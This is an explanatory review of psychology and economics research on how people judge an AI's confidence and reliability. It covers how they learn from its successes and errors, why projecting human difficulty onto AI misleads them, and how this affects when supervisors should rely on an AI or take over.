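Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to machines because they believe machines are more accurate at certain tasks. To test this, they had people watch two algorithms look for faint patterns. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, both were right about 65% of the time, and people no longer learned whether each choice was correct. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1).

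A belief about accuracy can therefore produce an illusion of confidence, but it may not account for the whole difference between machines and people. The experiment compared two algorithms, and its effect of about 4 points was less than half the gap between an AI and a person on the same kind of task. The 44 observations may have created a weaker belief than the one people already hold about machines, or something else about machines may add to the effect.

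The illusion also affected what people did. In another of the experiments, 52 people made their own choice and then saw the choice of an algorithm or another person, both equally accurate. When the two choices differed, people switched about 30% of the time. The estimated odds of switching, from a regression, were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm. Doubt about their own answers may contribute to this difference. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people felt less sure of their perceptual judgments when they thought they were working with a machine. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they would change their minds than the correctness of their answers was.

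In the pattern experiments, people rated every agent as less confident when the pattern was harder to see, but they lowered their ratings less for the machine. In the first experiment, each step in visibility changed the rating by 0.78 points for the person and 0.43 for the robot. The trivia workers similarly tended to give an AI the same score on hard and easy sets. Seeming confident is different from being reliable, since an observer may think an agent is sure of itself and wrong. But if supervisors judge real systems the same way, they may be slow to expect trouble when conditions get worse.

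People relied more on speed when judging the robot than when judging the person, and took a slow response from the robot as a stronger sign of doubt. With a real AI, a delay may only mean that the server is busy.

### What a single error does

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people have a "perfect automation schema", meaning that they expect a machine to work almost perfectly. A single visible error violates that expectation, whereas a colleague's error is less surprising because people know that people make mistakes. People should therefore trust the machine more at first, but after an error trust it less than a person who made the same one. Errors on tasks that look easy to a person seem to reduce trust especially sharply.

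A steep drop in trust after one error can be rational. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor believes that an AI is either sound, and fails 1 landing in 100, or faulty, and fails half of them. The supervisor gives a new AI a 90% chance of being sound. Before the first landing, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%. If that landing fails, the chance that the AI is faulty rises from 10% to 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or 85%, and the expected failure rate for the next landing rises to about 43%.

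The supervisor might also expect a human operator to fail 6% of the time, but consider this the normal rate for a competent person. If that belief carries as much weight as 100 observed landings, one more failure raises the expected rate only to about 7%. Both changes follow correctly from the starting beliefs. The supervisor goes wrong if the "sound or broken" picture is false, as it is for an AI that usually works well but occasionally fails on unusual cases.

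Forecasting is a good test of this because even the best forecaster is often wrong, so an error doesn't suggest a broken machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran such a test in 2015, with rewards for accuracy. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that people who had seen an algorithm err became less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. This happened in two kinds of forecasting, and in one of them the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. The researchers called this tendency *algorithm aversion*.

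Both predictions of the schema failed in three later experiments, in which about 820 people took advice on loan applications, simulated X-ray scans or containers in a simulated chemical plant. The adviser was an AI, a conventional decision-support system or a human expert, and half the participants saw it make one obvious error. People trusted the human expert more than the AI in all three tasks. The gap was 8 to 17 points, and average trust in the two ranged from about 66 to 85. Seeing an error generally lowered trust, but no more for the AI than for the expert. People also didn't expect the advisers to be perfect. In the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, they estimated the advisers' reliability at around 75%, when it was 90% or 100%.

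The choice of human adviser probably explains part of the conflict. Kelly and colleagues, and Colombatto and Fleming, compared the AI with another ordinary participant, as did much of the older research on the schema. People can easily think an AI is better than a stranger at trivia without thinking it is better than a radiologist at reading scans. Results from comparisons with ordinary participants may therefore be of little use to a hospital deciding between an AI and a specialist.

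### From one system to the next

When people see an AI fail, they also think less of other AI systems. In the 13 preregistered studies in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), 3,724 people read about failures by AI or by people in government work, such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. Participants generalized the AI's failures more broadly than the human ones. The researchers think this happens because people see AI systems as an outgroup, and members of an outgroup seem more alike than members of one's own group.

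Longoni and colleagues' participants expected different AIs to be about equally bad. The trivia workers made a similar assumption about a single AI, expecting it to be about equally good at every topic.

Some generalizing from one AI's failure to others is justified. Two copies of the same software will make the same mistake on the same case, while two people may not, and separate products may share an underlying model. A supervisor who hears that one copy of a landing AI has crashed in fog should worry about every other copy in fog. The crash is weak evidence about another developer's system, and almost no evidence about an algorithm that calculates benefits. People need to know which systems share parts to generalize correctly, and the public rarely has this information.

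### Learning from repeated success and failure

Supervisors usually see an AI succeed and fail many times, and each result changes their estimate of its reliability a little. Psychologists often describe this with the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a supervisor with a learning rate of 0.1 correctly believes that an AI is 95% reliable. After one failure, the estimate falls to 0.95 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.95), or 85.5%. If 20 successes then follow in a row, it climbs to about 98%. The AI has been 95% reliable throughout, but the supervisor underrates it just after a failure and overrates it after a long run of successes.

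Researchers compared this rule with several others, using data from 240 students at the University of Western Australia who classified ships with the help of automated advice. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most groups, the system's reliability changed without warning, for instance from 95% to 55% and back. The students' estimates followed these changes but lagged and never fully caught up. The most recent result had a large influence on their estimates.

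A version of the delta rule with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight groups. In this model, a person keeps two running estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by enough, the person takes this as a sign that the system has changed and reports the fast one instead.

For example, suppose both estimates start at 90%, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.4, and the person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than 30 points, and then reports the fast one. After one failure the slow estimate is 85.5% and the fast one is 54%, so the person reports 54%. If the next attempt succeeds, the estimates rise to about 86% and 72%, and the person goes back to reporting 86%. If it fails, the person reports 32%. The model can thus produce both a sharp reaction to an error and a quick recovery.

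Students differed a good deal, however. Among those whose data clearly favored one model, between 7% and 47% in each group were best described by a model with no learning. At most 9% fitted a model that weights all past results equally, which is the best way to estimate a reliability that never changes. Recent results should get extra weight only if the system might have changed, as an AI can after a software update.

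Nothing about the ships showed when the advice would be wrong, so students could learn the system's reliability but not foresee particular failures.

The ship experiments had no human adviser for comparison. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) made that comparison in an experiment with 900 people. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed the sequences showed an AI's predictions of share prices, others a human forecaster's, and others rolls of dice.

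People were more willing to count on another success after mostly successes than after mostly failures, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human forecaster and 30 for the dice. The timing of the successes made little difference for the AI or the human. With dice, people were about 14 points less likely to expect another success if the successes had come late in the sequence, as though the dice were due for a failure.

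Two planned tests gave different results on whether people reacted differently to the AI's record than to the human forecaster's. A comparison of each person's average reaction showed no significant difference, while a regression on all 19,440 separate decisions showed a stronger reaction to the human's record. But the regression accounted for differences between people only in how willing they were to count on success in general, not in how strongly they reacted to the record. Leaving out that second kind of variation can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is, so the first test seems more reliable. Even if the regression is right, its result contradicts the perfect automation schema, because a record of mostly failures counted slightly more against the human than against the AI.

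### Aversion and appreciation

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Herold and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people may prefer algorithms when they see them as competent or the task as objective. For example, Colombatto and Fleming's participants gave extra weight to an algorithm's advice on faint patterns.

The two findings can both be true. People may favor an algorithm before they have seen it fail and abandon it afterwards, as the perfect automation schema predicts. Inconsistent use of the word "aversion" adds to the confusion. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use it only when people reject an algorithm that is recognizably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better.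 A patient who prefers a human doctor to an algorithm, with no information about the accuracy of either, shows aversion only in the second sense.

Some studies ask people directly how many errors they expect. One of them, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, compares estimates for algorithms and human experts in three areas and finds no general difference. People expected a hiring algorithm to wrongly reject 4.6 fewer of every 100 suitable applicants than an expert would. They expected an algorithm for recognizing healthy behavior to make slightly more errors than an expert, by one or two percentage points. Their estimates for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime did not differ meaningfully. People underestimated the errors of algorithms that score credit or predict reoffending, and they would accept even fewer than they estimated. But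 their tolerance for algorithms compared with experts also depended on the area and the type of error, so these results are not evidence of a general double standard.

The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a press release about research on marketing failures, reports that consumers were more forgiving when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. People can forgive an algorithm and still expect it to fail again, just as most would replace a faulty thermostat without getting angry. They might also be furious with a careless engineer whom they still thought competent.

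In the final task of Herold and colleagues' experiment, participants chose whether an AI or a human forecaster would supply one last sequence. About 80% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, compared with only 57% of those who had watched an AI whose predictions were right half the time. Among those who had watched a human forecaster with exactly the same record, only 18% chose a human again. Without this last group, one could easily mistake a general reaction to poor performance for algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

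## Why does experience with people mislead us about AI?

A supervisor who sees an AI succeed or fail at one task has to decide what to expect on the next, which may be different. With people, we do this almost without thinking. We worry far more about an accountant who gets a simple addition wrong than about one who gets an obscure tax question wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this habit to AI, where it can mislead them. They call it *human projection*, the assumption that whatever is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI.

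### Why an easy mistake counts heavily against a person

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the habit with what they call the ability model. Each person or AI has a single level of ability, *a*, in a field such as mathematics, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the task's difficulty, *d*. Item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues also used, commonly gives this the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

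When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In an invented example, a manager thinks a new clerk is equally likely to be an expert (a = 2) or a novice (a = 0).

| Task | Expert succeeds | Novice succeeds | Chance that the clerk is a novice, after one failure | Chance that the clerk is a novice, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −2) | 98% | 88% | 87% | 47% |
| Hard (d = 2) | 50% | 12% | 64% | 19% |

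Experts almost never fail the easy task, so a clerk who fails it is probably a novice. Failing the hard task is much weaker evidence because experts fail it half the time. The manager learns much from a success only if it is on the hard task.

When a person fails an easy problem, we can infer that they would probably fail harder ones, because someone who can solve equations can nearly always add. Tests that estimate pupils' ability in mathematics rely on the same assumption. But suppose an AI fails one problem in five, whether the problem is easy or hard for people. Failing an easy problem is then no worse a sign than failing a hard one. A manager who judges the AI as they would a clerk will see one silly mistake, conclude that it is a novice and give it no hard problems, although it would solve 80% of them.

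Projection can also be partial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for an AI is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

A person with λ at 1 relies entirely on human difficulty, and a person with λ at 0 ignores it. The less someone knows about which tasks are hard for the AI, the higher λ should be, because human difficulty is their best guess. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore don't call projection a bias. Someone who judged every kind of task separately would avoid the mistake, but would need far more experience to learn anything about the AI.

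### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people was practically no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

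Other participants then predicted these results, with 911 predicting ChatGPT's and 222 predicting those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved each one. Participants earned money for accurate estimates. Neither group heard about the other.

Estimates for the person fell by 0.65 points for every point increase in how hard a problem was for people. Estimates for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points, when they should hardly have fallen at all. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. They made the opposite error about other people, underestimating them on easy problems and overestimating them on hard ones, but their estimates still predicted the person's results much better than they predicted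 ChatGPT's.

Participants also estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, learned how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and estimated again. Their confidence rose more after a success on a problem that is hard for people, and fell more after a failure on one that is easy for people. Both patterns appeared for ChatGPT as well as for the person, though the one for ChatGPT's failures was the weakest of the four. According to the regression estimate, confidence in ChatGPT fell about 5 points more when it failed a problem that nearly everyone can solve than when it failed one that three-quarters of people get wrong.

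### Sharing work between people and an AI

A single result gives people little evidence, so Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection persists with practice. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half of them easy for people and half hard, and assigned each one to either a random person or an AI. They learned whether the person or AI they chose had solved the problem, and earned a few cents if so. At the end, they chose between a person and the AI for ten more problems of each kind. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both.

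| Who does the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, the AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| The AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| The AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

Putting these success rates into the formula above shows how a person who projects fully would go wrong. If they had seen the AI only on hard problems, where it solves 66% and people solve 23%, they would expect it to solve 96% of the easy ones. If they had seen it only on easy problems, they would expect it to solve 14% of the hard ones. If they had seen it on both, the single level of ability that best fits the evidence would lead them to expect 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so they would give the AI every problem and lose six points.

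Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this. Someone who projects fully never settles on dividing the work between people and AI, because they think whichever is better at one kind of problem must be better at the other. They can settle on never using the AI, because they then see no results that could change their mind. As the technology improves, they adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

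Real participants did better than this. The researchers gave about half of them an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The rest had the same AI with the same success rates, but the instructions called it a "black box" and avoided any suggestion of a person. Of those with Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The share who chose the best division of work was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Since more than half chose the best division even with Morgan, most people can't have been projecting fully, at least after 60 problems.

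These percentages come from groups of 59 and 58, so the difference in full adoption is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier round with 309 people, fewer also gave everything to the black box, but no more of them made the best choice. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran the second round with the two sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". The claim that fewer people over-use an AI presented as a black box therefore has better support than the claim that they choose well.

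Calling the AI a black box also lowered people's initial expectations of it, which alone might have discouraged them from giving it every problem. But the difference remained at about 20 points after the researchers accounted for those expectations. By the end, people's estimates of how well the black box would do on easy problems were unrelated to their estimates for hard ones, as one would expect if they had stopped assuming a single level of ability. This helped because the AI's results were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. If an AI does struggle where people struggle, discouraging people from comparing it with humans could remove a useful cue.

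### Mistakes that no sensible person would make

People project more than their sense of difficulty onto AI. The students in the lander experiment, for instance, may have thought a craft outside the flags was in trouble because it would have been if a person were operating it. Dreyfuss and Raux looked for something similar in Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey turned books and articles on parenting into a stock of questions and answers, which the website's staff checked. It compares a parent's question with this stock and shows the answer to the closest match. Its advice is therefore sound, but sometimes it answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

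Some of these mismatches look much sillier than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless, but the mix-up is understandable. A recommendation for baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers had parents rate real exchanges for usefulness and for how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They then chose five pairs of answers that were about equally useless, with one answer in each pair clearly less reasonable than the other.

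They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second, a difference of about nine people.

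Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in its quality can't explain the gap between their estimates. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the silly mistakes misled people because Dewey is highly accurate overall. This is plausible, but they didn't compare several chatbots to find out whether those that make strange mistakes also make more mistakes overall. If they do, a strange mistake is a reasonable warning about an unfamiliar chatbot. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it doesn't show whether people would react more strongly to the same answer from a person.

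### From one answer to the next

People use language models for work that, unlike mathematics problems, can't be ranked from easy to hard. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize across 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, and could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered another question. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments.

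For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They changed it mainly when the questions seemed related, and wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their estimates. BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower people's expectations for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't affect their expectations for arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong one would lower them, much as the ability model implies.

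Such generalizations can be badly wrong. Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It also calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

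A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people choose for it. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do arithmetic, and the better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic uses it for nothing else, so its answers are always right. After seeing the better model solve a multivariable problem, the same user gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, the better model gets a third of them wrong.

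Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted far more, as they would for a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

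That is a narrow margin, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would think. Those estimates depended only on the two questions and whether the model had answered the first one correctly. A model that is right more often will therefore seem to inspire more confidence on all questions, including those it gets wrong. The 99% score depends almost entirely on those wrong answers, and it implies that people would have given each of the eight models a slightly more than 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The evidence that people foresee language models' failures poorly in general is much stronger than the evidence for GPT-4's last place. The score also does not count how many failures there are, and a model that fails a tenth as often does less damage even if people are just as bad at foreseeing its failures.

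### Weaker for AI, but not absent

These results seem to conflict with the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which people gave an AI much the same score however well they thought they had done. Why would people project their own difficulties onto AI if they think of it as so unlike themselves?

The findings differ mostly in degree. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment too, a problem's difficulty for humans affected expectations of an AI only about half as much as expectations of a person, and it accounted for 12% of the variation in estimates for ChatGPT against 39% for the person. The trivia workers also judged questions in sets of 12, in which hard and easy questions partly cancel out. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged single problems, ranging from some that everyone could solve to some that almost nobody could, which would make a weak effect of difficulty much easier to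 see.

The slope may be shallower for ChatGPT because people are more optimistic about it, not because they project less. Someone who thinks an AI is brilliant at mathematics will expect it to solve nearly everything, so their estimates will fall little as problems get harder. Of the estimates for ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for the person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope for people of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. However, selecting participants for high estimates also selects those who give high estimates to everything, which flattens the slope by itself. Both explanations probably play a part, and this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

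### Do newer systems fail where people do?

ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux say their results for ChatGPT can't be generalized to AI as a whole. The harm from projection depends on how closely a system's errors match what people find difficult. Recent studies mostly find a partial match that varies greatly by task.

*HUME* (2025) compares people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between human and model performance averaged 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order of difficulty. For GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the comparison, it was 0.47. These figures are rough because there are only 19 data points, but they don't suggest that the match gets closer as models improve. They also compare whole tasks, so they don't show which items within a task a model will get wrong,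 which is what a supervisor needs to know.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on individual Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle had three human attempts, and the models generally did better on puzzles that more of these attempts had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three attempts got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. But three failed human attempts were a poor reason to expect failure from GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from 2026, which solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers looked through these puzzles by hand but found no single explanation.

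Some features make a task harder for a model but not for people. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions whose answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about as well as usual. The human scores came from contests in which players race to press a buzzer, so the conditions weren't the same. Someone could foresee these errors by knowing that models learn a lot from Wikipedia, but not by going by how hard the question felt.

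*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools earlier research on grading pupils' short answers, finds no reliable link between how well human graders agree on a question and how well language models agree with the graders. People tend to disagree when a question or its marking scheme is ambiguous. Models often make mistakes because of children's spelling or the way the models break text into pieces. The paper warns schools and test companies against using one kind of difficulty to predict the other.

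In language, what is hard for people can more closely match what is hard for AI. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that sentence structures that are difficult for people are also difficult for language models. The models came closest to human accuracy on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation, and were further from it on sentences with several nested clauses. The mismatch is extreme in physical work. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review that cites this year's AI Index from Stanford University, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, most of which people do without thinking.

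Researchers often call this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the errors are local and opaque. A system may answer one question perfectly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Human difficulty is little help in predicting these errors, because a person would find both questions equally easy. Across broader differences between tasks, a correlation of about 0.5 means that human difficulty does help predict errors, so people who ignored it completely would also make mistakes. The studies of newer systems didn't test people's predictions of a system's errors, so they don't show whether people now give human difficulty too much weight.

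### When an AI fails at the easy things

If people project their expectations of humans onto AI, an AI that fails at easy tasks should put them off more than one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 adults in the United States and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool make ten attempts, in which the researchers had planted one, three or five errors. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for half the participants and in the most complex for the other half.

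Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from their own instructions. They would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so their bids measure how willing they are to rely on the tool.

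People who had seen the tool make one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams, who bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones, who bid 25. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than errors on hard ones did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams, but this result comes only from an exploratory analysis.

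The result is evidence against the idea that easy errors strongly discourage people from using an AI. It conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it seems to, because the effect they found for ChatGPT's failures was also small. If people's estimate of the chance of success falls by 5 percentage points, their bids for a 50-cent reward should fall by about 2.5 cents, and the diagram study can't rule out a difference of that size. The bids were also an insensitive measure of belief. If people went only by the tool's record, going from one error in ten to five should have lowered bids by about 20 cents, but they fell by only 6. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so their bids may have depended partly on how well they thought they had written them.

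The average bid also doesn't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that knowing when an AI will fail matters separately from whether it behaves as people expect. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without worry. In their experiment, both patterns of error were easy to spot because the failures clustered at one end of the scale. They expect errors with a less obvious cause, such as an unusual character in a label, to put people off more than errors on easy tasks do, but they have not tested this yet.

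## How does misjudging predictability change when people rely on an AI or step in?

How much it matters that a supervisor can't foresee an AI's failures depends on the consequences of their mistakes. A supervisor can take over at the slightest doubt if doing so has almost no downside, and should never take over if doing so is much worse than a failure. Between these extremes, they have to tell failing runs from good ones, and the lunar lander figures suggest that this middle range is narrower with an AI than with a human operator.

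### When is it worth stepping in?

Suppose that stepping in on a failing run saves an amount L, and stepping in on a good run costs an amount c. If the chance of failure is p, stepping in saves pL on average and costs (1 − p)c, so it is worth doing when

p > c ÷ (c + L)

If preventing a crash does nine times as much good as a needless takeover does harm, the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. With advice, a wrong answer usually does the same harm whether it comes from the person or the AI, so the person should rely on the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right on the case at hand.

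The students in the lander experiment could predict landings but not take over. We can still calculate what would happen if a supervisor predicted as well as they did and always stepped in after predicting a crash. The table applies Kandul and colleagues' averages, for students who knew who was flying, to 100 landings, 40 of which would fail.

| Who is flying | Failures caught (of 40) | Needless takeovers (of 60) | Chance of failure when the supervisor expects a crash | Chance of failure when the supervisor expects a safe landing |
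|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.7 | 23.0 | 48% | 33% |
| Human operator | 26.4 | 18.1 | 59% | 25% |

With the AI, this supervisor gains 21.7L − 23.0c by acting on their predictions, 40L − 60c by always stepping in, and nothing by never stepping in. Acting on their predictions is therefore the best of the three only if L is between 1.06 and 2.02 times c. Never stepping in is best below that range, and always stepping in is best above it. With the human operator, the range is 0.69 to 3.07 times c.

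Suppose preventing a crash does 2.5 times as much good as a needless takeover does harm. A supervisor should then act on their predictions when watching the human operator, but take over every time when watching the AI, which leaves little point in having the AI. Even when acting on predictions is the best policy for both, it gains less with the AI. If the ratio is 1.5, for example, never taking over and always taking over both gain nothing. Acting on predictions gains 9.5c per 100 landings with the AI and 21.4c with the human operator, where c is the harm from one needless takeover. Perfect foresight would gain 60c.

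These figures are based on group averages, which may not match any individual student's predictions. They also assume that every takeover on a failing run saves the craft, and that the supervisor needs the same amount of evidence to predict a failure whatever the values of L and c. A sensible supervisor would act on less evidence when crashes are more damaging, but the benefit of doing so is limited. If L is five times c, the bell-curve model implies that a supervisor with the students' sensitivity should take over on more than 99% of the AI's landings, compared with about 86% of the human operator's. The students' impressions of the AI contain too little information to justify leaving it alone.

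Failures are also much rarer in most real work. If only 5 landings in 100 failed and the students' hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, acting on predictions would be the best of the three policies when L was between about 13 and 26 times c for the AI, and between 9 and 39 times c for the human operator. Rarer failures change both ranges, but the AI's is still narrower.

### What happens if the supervisor doesn't notice the gap?

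The experiment measured predictions and beliefs about predictions. Its consequences for supervision are inference, and they depend on what the supervisor wrongly believes.

Suppose a supervisor has learned from long experience with human operators that 59% of the crashes they expect happen, and that 25% of the landings they expect to be safe fail. They then assume that the same figures apply to the AI. If L is between 0.69 and 1.06 times c, they will take over whenever they expect a crash, although never taking over would be better. If L is between 2.02 and 3.07 times c, they will leave alone the landings that look safe, although a third of these will fail and taking over every time would be better. Outside these ranges, they will still choose the best of the three policies despite their mistaken belief.

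The students might not have made this mistake, since they underrated their predictions of the human operator rather than overrating their predictions of the AI. The danger seems greater for a supervisor with years of feedback on human operators and little or none on the AI.

Misjudging predictability could also delay takeovers. Evidence about how a landing will end builds up as the craft descends, so a supervisor who waits until they are fairly sure will wait longer if the evidence is weak. By then it may be too late to save the craft. They could compensate by acting sooner, which would cause more needless takeovers, but a supervisor who thinks they can predict the AI as well as they can predict a person has no reason to do so.

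Managers who see no gap in predictability between the AI and the human operator would also have little reason to ask for better tools. In the example where L is 1.5 times c, a display that made the AI as predictable as the human operator would be worth about 12c per 100 landings, but these managers would value it at zero.

Kandul and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person in control of an AI: to prevent mistakes and to have someone accountable for them. Making someone accountable doesn't guarantee that they can prevent mistakes. Based on the lander figures, a supervisor who switches from overseeing the human operator to overseeing the AI will let through about five more crashes per 100 landings and make about five more needless takeovers, despite being just as careful. An employer who expects the same record as before will blame the supervisor for a difference caused by how the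 AI flies.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments on AI advice measure what people do with an AI's output, though most have no human adviser for comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

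People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better performer, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

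Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

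A rough calculation shows how different these two cases are, assuming that people's errors and the AI's are unrelated and that people keep any answer they share with the AI. With the reviews, either the person or the AI, but not both, would be right about 48% of the time. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of these cases. They would have done better by always following the AI, which would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves, so they seem to have recognized many of the AI's mistakes.

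A difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the lander experiment, in which better players were no better at predicting landings. Someone who knows birds can look at the picture and check the AI's answer. The students had to forecast how a landing would end, and knowing how to land a craft may not help much with that. Skill could therefore be more useful to a person who reviews an AI's finished work than to one who has to interrupt it.

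Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure is much less certain. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and some extraction errors may remain. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so the two analyses don't show that the shortfall has grown.

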